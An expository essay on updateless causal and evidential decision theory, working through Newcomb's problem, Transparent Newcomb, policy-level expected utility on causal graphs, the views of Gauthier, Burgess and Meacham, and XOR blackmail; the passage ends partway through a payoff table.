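# Updateless Causal Decision Theory and Updateless Evidential Decision Theory

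## Newcomb's problem, causal and evidential expected utility, and policies

Updateless causal decision theory (UCDT) and updateless evidential decision theory (UEDT) are theories of rational choice, which rank an agent's options given what she wants and believes. Most such theories rank single actions at the moment of choosing, but UCDT and UEDT rank policies. A policy assigns an action to every observation the agent might make, and its rank depends on its expected value before she has observed anything. Once she has picked a policy, she follows it even in situations where a different action would get her more of what she wants.

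UCDT and UEDT differ in how they value a policy. UCDT values it by what would follow if something installed it in the agent, while UEDT values it by what she should expect on learning that she has it. In many problems the two values are equal. The cases where they differ come from a much older dispute between causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT), the two standard theories for choosing single actions. The newer dispute is hard to follow without the older one.

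*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) uses the abbreviations UCDT and UEDT for two of the six decision theories in its grid. Philosophers had already discussed UCDT under names such as policy-CDT, and Wei Dai had proposed an "updateless decision theory" in an online post in 2009.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb invented the puzzle that is central to most of this literature, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it. *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick, 1969) asks readers to suppose a being whose power to predict their choices they trust enormously. In the usual version today, an agent faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000, and the other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing").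 A predictor with a record of 99% correct predictions has put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if and only if it predicted that she would one-box. It has already made its prediction and left, and she knows all of this.

| | Predictor foresaw one-boxing | Predictor foresaw two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In each column, the payoff in the bottom row is $1,000 more than in the top row, so the agent is better off taking both boxes whatever the predictor did. Decision theorists say that two-boxing dominates. But the opaque box is empty for nearly everyone who takes both boxes and contains the million for nearly everyone who takes only that box, which looks like a very good reason to leave the other box behind.

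Nozick strengthened the case for two-boxing with an example that the textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* retells. Suppose a friend of the agent helped to fill the boxes, knows what is in them, and can tell her which choice would leave her richer. The friend will say "both" whether the opaque box is empty or full, because taking both yields $1,000 more in either case. The agent therefore knows the advice in advance, and it is odd to reject advice that she knows a fully informed friend would give. One-boxers reply that the only goal in the problem is money and that one-boxing is the reliable way to get it. Philosophers have argued about this for more than fifty years, and Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, reports that there is still no consensus on which theory captures rational behaviour.

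### The two calculations

Both camps maximise expected utility, meaning the average of the possible payoffs weighted by how probable each is. They disagree about which probabilities to use. Let A be the agent's act, O what she has observed, and U her utility, with dollars standing in for utility. Then:

EDT: choose the act a with the highest E[U | A = a, O = o].

CDT: choose the act a with the highest E[U | do(A = a), O = o].

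The bar in the EDT formula denotes ordinary conditional probability. The agent supposes she has learned that she will do a, updates her other beliefs accordingly, and calculates the utility she then expects. The do(·) in the CDT formula denotes an intervention that sets the act from outside, so only the act's effects change. In Newcomb's problem the agent observes nothing before choosing, so O drops out.

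For EDT, learning that she one-boxes makes the agent 99% confident that the box is full:

E[U | one-box] = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000.

Learning that she two-boxes makes her 99% confident that it is empty:

E[U | two-box] = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

An EDT agent one-boxes because one-boxing has a much higher conditional expected payoff. (*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) mistakenly gives the one-boxing figure as $999,000 at one point, but correctly gives $990,000 elsewhere.) This would be true even with a much less accurate predictor. If the predictor is equally accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers, one-boxing has the higher conditional expectation whenever that accuracy exceeds 50.05%.

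For CDT, the act has no effect on what is already in the box. Let p be the agent's credence that the box is full, whatever that happens to be:

E[U | do(one-box)] = p × $1,000,000.

E[U | do(two-box)] = p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000.

The expected payoff of two-boxing is exactly $1,000 higher for every p. An agent who knows that she follows CDT, and knows that the predictor knows it, will set p near 0.01. She then expects only about $11,000 from two-boxing and will most likely get $1,000. She still two-boxes, because p is the same in both calculations.

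CDT has several formulations, and the do(·) notation is one of the later ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* recounts that Robert Stalnaker suggested in a 1972 letter that the agent should use the probability of the conditional "if I were to do this, that would happen" instead of a conditional probability, and that Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the idea in 1978. In David Lewis's 1981 formulation, the agent averages over hypotheses about how the things she cares about depend causally on her acts, weighting each hypothesis by her unconditional credence in it. In Newcomb's problem, the relevant hypotheses are "I get the contents of a full box if I take it" and "I get the contents of an empty one". Their weights are p and 1 − p, which gives the same sum as above. Gibbard and Harper also introduced terms for the contrast between EDT and CDT. The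 EDT quantity measures how *auspicious* an act is, meaning how good it would be as news, and the CDT quantity measures its *efficacy*.

One weakness of the EDT formula is that conditional probability is undefined when the condition has probability zero. An agent who is certain that she will two-box therefore cannot calculate the expected utility of one-boxing. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that EDT can then only recommend what she was already certain of doing. The figures of $990,000 and $11,000 hold only if she gives each act a nonzero probability.

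### Conditioning and intervening

The difference between the bar and the do(·) is easier to see away from boxes and predictors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* uses a weather example of Richard Jeffrey's, who also wrote the classic exposition of EDT. A drop in air pressure causes the mercury in a barometer to fall, and it also causes a storm. As a causal graph, in which each arrow runs from a cause to its direct effect, this has three nodes:

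mercury ← pressure → storm

Suppose that air pressure drops on one day in five, that the barometer's mercury always falls and a storm always comes when it does, and that neither happens otherwise. Somebody who sees the mercury fall should be certain of a storm, because the fall is evidence of low pressure. Conditioning on the fall therefore gives P(storm | mercury low) = 1. If somebody instead lowers the mercury by drawing some out of the tube by hand, its level is no longer evidence about the air pressure. The chance of a storm remains one in five, so P(storm | do(mercury low)) = 0.2.

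The arithmetic behind this is short. A causal graph lets one write the probability of everything together as a product, with one factor for each variable given its direct causes:

P(pressure) × P(mercury | pressure) × P(storm | pressure).

To intervene on the mercury, we strike out the middle factor and substitute the chosen value wherever "mercury" appears in the other factors. On the graph, do(·) cuts every arrow into the variable and keeps every arrow out of it. Sjölander describes the same operation on equations, where we delete the equation that determined the variable and substitute the constant for the variable in all the others. An intervention can change anything downstream of the variable, meaning reachable from it along the arrows, but nothing upstream. Nothing is downstream of the mercury here, so nothing else changes.

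Newcomb's problem contains the same three-node shape. The agent's disposition, the state of mind the predictor studied, is in the place of the air pressure. Her act is the mercury, and the contents of the opaque box are the storm:

act ← disposition → contents

The money she receives then depends causally on both her act and the contents. When she conditions on one-boxing, her act is evidence about her disposition, and therefore about the contents. When she intervenes on her act, do(·) removes the arrow from her disposition to the act, so the contents keep their old probability p.

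Experiments can also distinguish the quantities. MacDermott and colleagues observe that anyone could estimate the EDT numbers by watching similar people face the boxes and recording their choices and payoffs. Estimating the CDT numbers requires a randomised trial, in which an outsider assigns the acts and the predictor cannot foresee the assignment. Suppose half the population leans towards one-boxing and the predictor identifies each person's leaning with 99% accuracy, so that half the opaque boxes are full. An observer would record average payoffs of $990,000 for one-boxers and $11,000 for two-boxers. An experimenter who flipped a coin for each person would record averages of $500,000 for those told to take one box and $501,000 for those told to take both. The blog post *Intervenionist decision theory without interventions* illustrates the underlying point with a health study. Someone in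 the treatment group takes the product because the experimenter assigned it to her, so her taking it is no evidence that she worries about her health.

In *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), Glymour and Meek concluded that much of the debate between causal and evidential decision theorists is misplaced. In their view, the two camps need not disagree about the formula for expected utility. They condition on different events. Evidential theorists condition on the act itself, and causal theorists condition on an intervention that brings the act about. This explains why their calculations differ, but I doubt it can settle what to do in Newcomb's problem. The agent still has to decide whether to treat her choice as an intervention or as an effect of her earlier state of mind, which the predictor used to make its forecast.

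### From acts to policies

So far the agent has chosen without seeing what is in the boxes. In Newcomb's problem, an EDT agent would prefer not to look before choosing. If she sees the contents, she will take both boxes whatever she finds, and two-boxers can expect $11,000. If she doesn't, she will take one box and can expect $990,000. She would therefore pay up to $979,000 to stop the predictor from showing her the contents. A CDT agent would pay nothing, because she takes both boxes either way.

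In the Transparent Newcomb problem the lid is off from the start. The agent can see into both boxes, and the second one, as MacDermott and colleagues set the problem up, holds the million if and only if the predictor foresaw that she would one-box *upon seeing that box full*. Suppose she walks in and sees the million. The observation now enters both formulas:

E[U | A = one-box, O = full] = E[U | do(A = one-box), O = full] = $1,000,000.

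E[U | A = two-box, O = full] = E[U | do(A = two-box), O = full] = $1,001,000.

CDT and EDT agree here, and both agents take the extra $1,000. The CDT agent's reasoning is unchanged. The EDT agent switches to two-boxing because her only reason for one-boxing was that it gave her evidence about the contents, which she can now see. The predictor's 99% accuracy does not affect either calculation. If the EDT agent sees an empty box, she compares $1,000 with nothing and again takes both boxes.

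But the predictor leaves the box empty for an agent who would take both boxes on seeing the million, so she will rarely get to make the choice that the two formulas recommend. Neither formula accounts for this, since each starts from the observation she has already made. Accounting for it requires evaluating her policy, which specifies what she would do after each observation she might make.

Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, define a policy as a map from observations to actions. Transparent Newcomb has two observations and two acts, hence four policies. They also give a reason to think that choosing among policies loses nothing. An agent who does so can always act as if she had conditioned on her observations, since the policy "take both boxes whatever you see" is one of her options, whereas an agent who conditions on what she sees cannot always follow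 the best policy.

### Why the prediction must depend on the policy

The words "upon seeing that box full" are easy to skim over, but the problem falls apart without them. Some versions have the predictor fill the box if and only if it predicts that the agent will one-box, full stop. The prediction then influences what she sees, what she sees influences her act, and her act is what the prediction was about. Going through the four policies shows what goes wrong:

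| Act on seeing full | Act on seeing empty | If the predictor fills the box | If it leaves the box empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | One-box | Prediction correct | Prediction wrong |
| One-box | Two-box | Prediction correct | Prediction correct |
| Two-box | One-box | Prediction wrong | Prediction wrong |
| Two-box | Two-box | Prediction wrong | Prediction correct |

The agent in the third row one-boxes only when the million is missing. No prediction of her act can come true, so no predictor can be 99% accurate about her. The problem with the second row is milder. Either prediction would come true, and the story does not determine which one the predictor makes.

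MacDermott and colleagues discuss this difficulty and report Christopher Meacham's proposal to avoid it by banning agents from following such policies. Such a ban seems a serious drawback in a theory meant to compare policies. MacDermott and colleagues instead let the prediction depend on the agent's decision rule, and treat a prediction of what she would do on one particular observation as a special case. The contrarian in the third row is then no longer a problem. The predictor correctly foresees that she would take both boxes on seeing the million, so it leaves the box empty. She then takes only the empty box and gets no money.

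The same distinction determines what counts as an error by the predictor. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) notes that the prediction concerns only what the agent would do on seeing both boxes full. If the predictor misjudges an agent who would have one-boxed, she sees an empty box. She can then take the $1,000 without contradicting any prediction, because the predictor made none about what she would do in that case.

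On a graph, the faulty version needs an arrow from act to prediction and a chain of arrows from prediction back to act. These form a cycle, and the product of factors used above for the barometer works only for graphs without cycles. MacDermott and colleagues avoid the cycle with a *mechanised causal graph*, which has an extra node for the rule that governs each ordinary variable. The agent's policy, written π, gets its own node. Arrows lead from π to her act and, through the rule that governs the predictor, from π to the prediction. Another arrow leads from the prediction to her act, because she sees the result. The graph now has no cycles, so it makes sense to ask what would happen if π were different, or what one would expect on learning what π is.

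### What "updateless" means

UCDT and UEDT replace the older pair of questions with those two. *Smoking Lesion Steelman* (Demski, 2017) defines an updateless theory as the result of asking an agent with some other decision theory to choose a policy as soon as she is born, rather than letting her use that theory all along. Asking a CDT agent gives updateless CDT, and asking an EDT agent gives updateless EDT.

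UCDT: choose the policy π with the highest E[U | do(π)].

UEDT: choose the policy π with the highest E[U | π].

These formulas replace the act in the CDT and EDT formulas with the policy π and drop the observation O. MacDermott and colleagues stress that both changes are necessary. Suppose the agent ranks policies but has conditioned on seeing the million. Every policy that assigns two-boxing to a full box is then worth $1,001,000 to her, and every policy that assigns one-boxing to it is worth $1,000,000, so she takes both boxes as before. The chance of ever seeing the million enters the comparison only if she ranks the policies without conditioning on that observation, and under either updateless theory she then leaves the $1,000 behind.

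Demski's usage is narrower than Dai's. Dai's original updateless decision theory relied on a "mathematical intuition module", which was meant to work out what would follow if a given computation had a different output. Demski's definition omits this module. It changes only what CDT and EDT choose and when they choose it, so any difference between UCDT and UEDT must come from the difference between do(π) and π.

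## The causal view: replace the whole policy before the predictor looks

A causal theory can recommend one-boxing, which may seem contradictory because the argument for two-boxing was also causal. It seems less so if somebody other than the agent makes the choice.

Suppose that on Monday an engineer can replace the agent's whole decision algorithm, the procedure that takes her from what she sees to what she does. On Tuesday the predictor will examine her, model how she decides, and either fill the opaque box or leave it empty. On Wednesday she will choose. The engineer wants her to end the week as rich as possible. He follows ordinary CDT, so he counts only the effects of what he does. He can install an algorithm that takes only the opaque box or one that takes both boxes.

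The algorithm the engineer installs will cause her act on Wednesday. It will also cause the prediction, because the predictor will examine it. If he installs the one-boxing algorithm, there is a 99% chance that the predictor recognises it and puts the million in the box. If he installs the two-boxing algorithm, there is a 99% chance that the box stays empty. The expected payoff is $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, so he installs the one-boxing algorithm. His reasoning is causal because he counts the effect of his choice on what is in the box, rather than treating the choice as good news about something he can't affect.

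If he had arrived on Tuesday night, after the prediction, he would have installed the two-boxing algorithm, because he could no longer affect the opaque box and the other box always adds $1,000. His theory and his aim are the same on both days, but on Monday the algorithm he installs can still affect the prediction.

Under UCDT, the agent should choose on Wednesday as the engineer would have chosen on Monday. In the formula E[U | do(π)], do(π) stands for the engineer installing the policy π.

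In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein make the same observation about blackmail. An AI system has grown rich by trading stocks. A researcher who can predict its behaviour from its source code has written a virus that would cost each of them $150 million. Once he releases the virus, the system can stop it only by wiring him $100 million within a day. He will release it only if he is confident that the system will pay. A system that follows CDT pays after the release, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. Yet anyone who used CDT to decide which system to build would build one that refuses. Suppose the researcher predicts correctly 99% of the time and releases the virus exactly when he predicts payment. Systems that pay then lose $99 million on average, compared with $1.5 million for systems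 that refuse.

With enough notice, an agent could do the engineer's job herself. On Monday, a CDT agent would pay up to $979,000 for a device that forced her to one-box on Wednesday. But MacDermott and colleagues observe that an agent can get the same results without a device by doing what she would have wanted to bind herself to do, even if she never thought about it beforehand. The post *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) describes this idea as "generalized precommitment".

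### The engineer's calculation on a causal graph

In the mechanised graph of MacDermott and colleagues, two routes lead from the agent's policy to the money:

policy → act → payoff

policy → prediction → payoff

(Leaving out the node for the predictor's rule makes no difference to the sums.) The probability of everything except the payoff is then a product of three factors:

P(π) × P(prediction | π) × P(act | π).

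A CDT agent intervenes on the act. This removes the third factor, which links policy to act, and leaves the other two unchanged. Summing the product of those two over the policies she might have gives the overall probability that the predictor predicted one-boxing, which is the p of the earlier CDT calculation. Since p is the same for both acts, two-boxing has an expected payoff $1,000 higher.

A UCDT agent intervenes on the policy, which strikes out only the first factor. The chosen π then goes into both of the others, so the intervention reaches the payoff through the act and through the prediction:

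E[U | do(π = one-box)] = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000.

E[U | do(π = two-box)] = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

An EDT agent arrived at the same two figures by treating her act as evidence about the box. Here the full box is an effect of the policy, in the ordinary physical sense of "effect". The predictor scans her brain or reads her code, and what it finds depends on the policy she has. (A predictor who had collected all its information before she had any policy would not be downstream of it, and the second route would disappear.)

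### Transparent Newcomb

When the agent can see into both boxes, she has four policies to compare. Intervening on her policy changes how likely the second box is to be full. The contents determine what she sees, and her policy then determines what she does.

| Act on seeing full | Act on seeing empty | E[U \| do(π)] |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | Two-box | 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010 |
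| One-box | One-box | 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000 |
| Two-box | Two-box | 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000 |
| Two-box | One-box | 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $0 = $10,010 |

UCDT selects the policy in the first row, which is to take one box if the million is there and both if it isn't. Since the predictor looks only at what she would do on seeing a full box, she loses nothing by taking the $1,000 when the box is empty. This happens in one case in a hundred, so it adds $10 on average, which is the difference between the first two rows.

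The third row is the policy of CDT and EDT agents. MacDermott and colleagues also value it at $11,000, but the sum in their footnote comes to $10,990. They count $1,000,000 for an agent who finds the box full because the predictor made a mistake, but she takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000. The missing $1,000, at a probability of 1%, accounts for the $10 difference.

An agent who follows the best policy sees the million in 99 cases out of 100 and leaves $1,000 behind, even though she knows the million is hers whatever she does. This costs her $990 on average compared with always taking both boxes. In return, the probability that the million is there rises from 1% to 99%, which is worth $980,000. Her policy would still beat always taking both boxes with a far worse predictor, as long as its accuracy exceeded about 50.03%.

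### Why either change alone fails

UCDT differs from CDT in that it ranks policies instead of acts and does not update on the observation. The table below shows Transparent Newcomb under all four combinations of making or omitting these two changes. In each cell, the first amount is the value of one-boxing when the box is full, and the second is the value of always taking both boxes.

| | Conditioning on seeing the million | Not conditioning on any observation |
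|---|---|---|
| Intervening on the act | $1,000,000 against $1,001,000 | p × $1,000,000 against p × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |
| Intervening on the policy | $1,000,000 against $1,001,000 | $990,010 against $11,000 |

In the first column, the agent takes the full box as given, so her policy can affect the outcome only through her act. MacDermott and colleagues add that it is hard to construct a reasonable problem in which ranking policies instead of acts would change the choice of an agent who conditions on her observation. They suggest that every theory in their grid might therefore be seen as a way of ranking policies, with only some of the theories taking the current observation as given.

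The top right cell shows what happens if she drops the observation but still intervenes on her act. The box is now full with some probability p. Because the intervention cuts the link between her policy and her act, p is the same whether she takes one box or both, so she takes both for the extra $1,000. Dropping the observation only turns Transparent Newcomb back into Newcomb's problem, where the box is opaque and CDT agents two-box anyway.

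In Newcomb's problem the agent sees nothing before choosing, so only the move from act to policy affects what the theory recommends. The second change, dropping the observation, matters only where she can respond differently to different observations.

A UCDT agent still uses what she observes. As Soares and Fallenstein describe it, she goes through the possible policies, picks the best, then looks up what it assigns to the observation she actually made. If she finds the box empty, she takes both boxes, and if she finds it full, she takes only one. She does not use the observation to rank the policies again. Soares and Fallenstein compare this to acting as if she could not tell whether she was really seeing the virus or existed only in the blackmailer's forecast.

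### Assigning policies at random

The UCDT figures can be measured just as those of CDT can. MacDermott and colleagues propose a randomised trial like the one for CDT, except that the experimenter assigns decision rules instead of acts, and the predictor examines the participants after they have received their new rules. In Newcomb's problem, the one-boxing group would average $990,000 and the two-boxing group $11,000. Transparent Newcomb would need four groups, one for each policy in the table.

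Suppose each participant gets a card saying "take one box" as she walks up to the table. The predictor has already finished, so the trial again estimates the effect of an act. To estimate the effect of a policy, the experimenter has to change whatever the predictor inspects, and do so before it looks. Nobody knows how to do this to a person, but it is easy with a computer program, because the experimenter can write the code that the predictor will read.

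This gives UCDT an advantage over functional decision theory (FDT), in which the agent supposes that her decision procedure gives a different output wherever anything computes it. MacDermott and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows, even in principle, which experiments would measure the effects of such a change.

### Gauthier and Burgess

Philosophers judged dispositions and plans by their effects well before anyone drew mechanised graphs. David Gauthier did so in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), which tries to derive a reason for moral behaviour from self-interest. MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* outlines his argument as follows. A disposition to cooperate with similarly disposed people brings a person more utility in her dealings with them than any other disposition she could practically have, so it is rational to acquire it. Once she has it, it is rational to act on it, even though doing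 so constrains her pursuit of her own preferences.

Derek Parfit (2001) rejected the last step of this reasoning. In his example, people who negotiate agreements cannot always hide their intentions, so being trustworthy, and really keeping her promises, may well benefit a person. Gauthier inferred that keeping a promise is rational even when it makes the promiser worse off. Parfit replied that it could be rational to give oneself a disposition and still irrational to act on it. He also pointed out that different dispositions can be in a person's interest at different times.

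A two-boxer can likewise say that the engineer was right to install the one-boxing algorithm on Monday, but that the agent would still do better to take both boxes on Wednesday. The engineer's calculation doesn't refute this, because it compares algorithms to install on Monday, not acts on Wednesday. UCDT needs the further premise that an agent should do whatever the best policy to install would have her do. Much of the philosophical dispute about UCDT is over that premise.

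Gauthier himself later weakened it in *Assure and Threaten* (1994), which still judged ways of deliberating by how well a life goes for someone who follows them. But by his principles, as MacIntosh (2022) lists them, nobody can rationally form or carry out an intention that she expects to leave her worse off than if she had never had it. An agent who leaves the $1,000 in Transparent Newcomb passes this test easily, because the box would probably be empty if she had never intended to one-box on seeing it full.

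Suppose the AI system intends to refuse blackmail, but the researcher makes one of his rare mistakes and releases the virus against it anyway. Refusing now costs $150 million. Without that intention, the system would almost certainly have faced the same virus, paid, and lost $100 million. By Gauthier's principle, both refusing and intending to refuse would therefore be irrational. Under UCDT, the system should still refuse, because a policy of refusing loses $1.5 million on average, while a policy of paying loses $99 million. Soares and Fallenstein credit Gauthier's 1994 paper with the idea of choosing among whole policies, but by then Gauthier would not have required an agent to keep to its policy in a case like this one.

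Simon Burgess's *The Newcomb problem* (2004) divides Newcomb's problem into two stages, before and after the predictor has obtained the information it will use. In the first stage, the agent can still influence whether the million goes into the box, and she needs to commit herself to one-boxing to make that as likely as possible. In the second stage she has no such influence, and Burgess holds that the evidence then favours two-boxing without qualification. The stages correspond to the engineer's Monday and Tuesday night. Burgess's advice for the first stage agrees with UCDT, but the two theories disagree about an agent who never made the commitment and now stands in front of the boxes. Burgess would have her take both, while UCDT would have her one-box as though she had committed to it.

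Burgess (2012), in *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, compares Newcomb's problem to the toxin puzzle, in which a billionaire offers a fortune to anyone who, at midnight, intends to drink an unpleasant but harmless toxin the next day. The billionaire pays for the intention alone, before the time comes to drink. In Burgess's view, both problems show that someone can have a reason to intend an act without having a reason to do it.

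The blog post *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* presses this objection with two characters, Rachel, who takes both boxes, and Irene, who takes one. Rachel doesn't envy Irene's choice, but she wishes she had had Irene's disposition, so that the predictor filled the box, and had then taken both boxes. A defender of UCDT can answer that no policy can combine the two, because a policy that ends in taking both boxes is the two-boxing policy, and a predictor that reads policies will identify it 99% of the time. This is a good answer to anyone who hopes to outwit the predictor. It is weaker against Parfit, who can agree that Rachel's wish is impossible and still say that two-boxing is the rational act for anyone facing the choice.

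*Disposition-Based Decision Theory* repairs Gauthier's early formulation and defends the result. It concludes that the traditional arguments from intuitions about cases give no strong reason to prefer either the disposition-based theory or CDT. Its case for dispositions is based instead on what people actually use the notion of rationality for.

### Meacham's cohesive decision theory

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, discusses a case with no predictor, which avoids the suspicion that the predictor in Newcomb's problem simply pays people to be irrational. The case comes from Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before. He offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that he has offered them all within two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her: 1/2 for the first, 1/4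 for the second, and so on. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she loses her place in the Garden of Eden, which is worth 10 to her.

Suppose Eve thinks that taking one piece doesn't affect whether she takes the others. One piece cannot turn a finite number of pieces into an infinite number, so she is better off taking it whatever she does about the rest. If Eve follows CDT, she reasons this way at every offer, so she eats the whole apple, loses Eden, and ends with 1 − 10 = −9. She would have had 0 if she had refused every piece, and very nearly 1 if she had stopped after the first hundred.

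Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne saw no fault in the theory here. On their view, Eve's trouble is that she cannot bind herself to stop, and some situations exploit rational agents who lack that ability. Meacham disagrees. An Eve who can bind herself has extra options, so she faces a different problem, and a theory's success with that problem does not excuse its failure with this one. He grants that nobody could blame the theory if every theory failed unless Eve could bind herself. But some theories do not fail, and he constructs one. With his symbols slightly changed, its formula is:

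CoEU(s) = Σ c₀(w : s) × u₀(w), summed over all possibilities w.

Here s is a "comprehensive strategy", which assigns an act to every decision problem the agent might face. The function c₀ gives her initial credences, u₀ gives her initial utilities, and CoEU is short for "cohesive expected utility". The colon is a placeholder that can be read in two ways. The theory is evidential if c₀(w : s) is the ordinary conditional probability of w given s, and causal if it is a causal probability. The agent finds the strategy with the highest CoEU and performs the act it assigns to her present problem. The causal version is nearly identical to UCDT and was published more than a decade before MacDermott and colleagues used that abbreviation.

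Eve's case also exposes a gap in the UCDT formula. Stopping one piece later is always slightly better, so no policy has the highest value. Meacham allows an agent in this position to choose any option whose value is close enough to the upper limit, and UCDT needs a similar allowance.

Cohesive theory, unlike Gauthier's, does not require Eve to have made a plan or to have unusual strength of will. At each of Satan's offers, she works out which strategy would have been good from the start and does what it assigns. This is an advantage, since an agent can't always foresee her problems, but it has a consequence that Meacham himself finds counterintuitive. Consider an alcoholic who enjoys the company at her local bar and believes that she will start drinking if she goes. The strategy "go and don't drink" is better than staying at home, so according to the theory she should go. UCDT has the same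 difficulty. Under the intervention do(π), she has the whole policy and follows all of it, so her doubts about following it do not affect the calculation. The engineer avoids this difficulty because he can install sobriety along with the trip to the bar, which the alcoholic can't do.

### Whether the agent controls her policy

The alcoholic's problem leads to a broader objection. Unlike the engineer, the agent cannot replace her own algorithm. At the table on Wednesday she has to decide with the one she has, so it seems irrelevant how well she would have done with another.

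Abram Demski addresses this objection in *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a 2021 conversation between researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and staff of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He agrees that an agent cannot change its whole algorithm, so it makes little sense to evaluate different possible algorithms. But he says the agent does control its policy, which is roughly the mapping from inputs to outputs that the algorithm implements.

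Two programs can take the same action on every input but differ in speed or in the language they are written in. An agent can't make herself a faster thinker by thinking about Newcomb's problem, but she can settle which act she takes on each observation, and the predictor responds only to that. If it filled the box only for programs written in a certain language, the engineer would still have a useful choice to make on Monday, but the agent would have none on Wednesday. Demski's reply therefore narrows the replacement argument to problems in which the payoffs depend on what the agent would do, such as Newcomb's problem.

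A two-boxer can accept that she controls her policy but object that the control comes too late. Her choice on Wednesday of what to do when she sees a full box does not physically cause anything on Tuesday. Demski thinks she should reason as if she controlled every instance of her reasoning, including any that the predictor ran, but that goes beyond physical causation. Someone who defends UCDT with physical causation has to explain why an agent on Wednesday should use an evaluation that was appropriate on Monday.

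One answer appeals to stability. Brian Skyrms asked in 1982 whether a decision rule would recommend itself if an agent used it to choose among rules, and Meacham shows that CDT sometimes would not. On Monday, a CDT agent who knows what is coming would choose to become someone who one-boxes on Wednesday, while a UCDT agent would not change herself. Meacham treats this kind of failure as a prima facie reason to look for another rule. That seems about right, because wanting to be someone who acts a certain way is not always a reason to act that way. The alcoholic would like to be someone who goes to the bar and doesn't drink, but that gives her no reason to go.

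Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, defends a "policy-based causal decision theory" on other grounds. Barnett agrees with CDT that only causal dependence matters to a decision, but thinks it wrongly ignores predictors and simulations. An agent who takes them into account must refuse to condition on some of what she observes, which Barnett admits is counterintuitive but regards as a virtue when she needs to give a reliable assurance. Suppose she needs a neighbour's help with her harvest today and offers to help with his tomorrow. If he knows that she will decide afresh tomorrow, when she will have nothing to gain by helping, he has no reason to believe her. If he knows that she acts on the policy that was best before he decided, he can accept the offer, and both harvests come in. A causal theorist of Burgess's kind would advise her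 to commit herself before the neighbour decides, and would disagree with Barnett only about an agent who got his help without having committed herself.

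## The evidential view: choose the policy that is the best news

A defender of UCDT has to explain why an agent who already faces the boxes should choose as though the prediction had not yet been made. An evidential theorist has less to explain, because a policy can be evidence about the past as well as the future. If the predictor made its prediction on Tuesday, learning on Wednesday that somebody has a one-boxing policy is as good a reason to think it predicted one-boxing as learning this on Monday would have been. UEDT therefore does not need an engineer. The agent ranks each policy by E[U | π], the utility she would expect if she learned only that she had policy π.

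If the agent learns that her policy is to one-box in Newcomb's problem, she becomes 99% confident that the predictor foresaw this and filled the box. In Transparent Newcomb, if she learns that she would one-box on seeing the million, she becomes 99% confident that she will see it. Every policy in both problems therefore has the same value as under UCDT, so she leaves the $1,000 behind.

Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, reject EDT but fairly state the intuition behind it, which is that someone who wants to know how much utility an act would bring should look only at the possibilities in which she performs it. In Newcomb's problem, the probability that the box is full in those possibilities is just the probability that it is full conditional on the act. A CDT agent who expects to two-box values one-boxing at about $10,000, though she knows that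 nearly everyone who one-boxes leaves with a million. An evidentialist finds this valuation strange. UEDT applies the same intuition to policies instead of acts.

### XOR blackmail

David Lewis argued in 1981 that EDT recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news". His example was Newcomb's problem, which does not persuade anyone who thinks one-boxing is right. Soares and Fallenstein gave a less contested example in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, and Yudkowsky and Soares later retold it as a story about termites.

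An agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor who never lies and, for simplicity, never errs finds out whether the rumour is true. It also predicts whether she would pay it $1,000 on receiving a certain letter. It sends the letter if and only if exactly one of two things is true: the house has termites, or she would pay. The letter explains this arrangement. Yudkowsky and Soares word the condition as a choice between "no termites and you will pay" and "termites and you will not pay", which is equivalent. They don't give the rumour a probability, so suppose it has a 1% chance of being true. The problem is usually called "XOR blackmail", after the logician's term for an exclusive "or", but in LessWrong's *Termite dilemma*, Yudkowsky objects that this is not what people normally mean by blackmail.

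An EDT agent who has just read the letter reasons that, if the letter is true, paying would mean her house is sound and refusing would mean it is infested.

E[U | A = pay, O = letter] = −$1,000.

E[U | A = refuse, O = letter] = −$1,000,000.

So she pays, although paying has no effect on whether her house has termites. A greedy predictor can collect $1,000 from every EDT agent whose house has none.

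Before any letter arrives, the comparison comes out the other way:

| Policy on receiving the letter | Termites (1%) | No termites (99%) | E[U \| π] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 | −$10,990 |
| Refuse | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing | −$10,000 |

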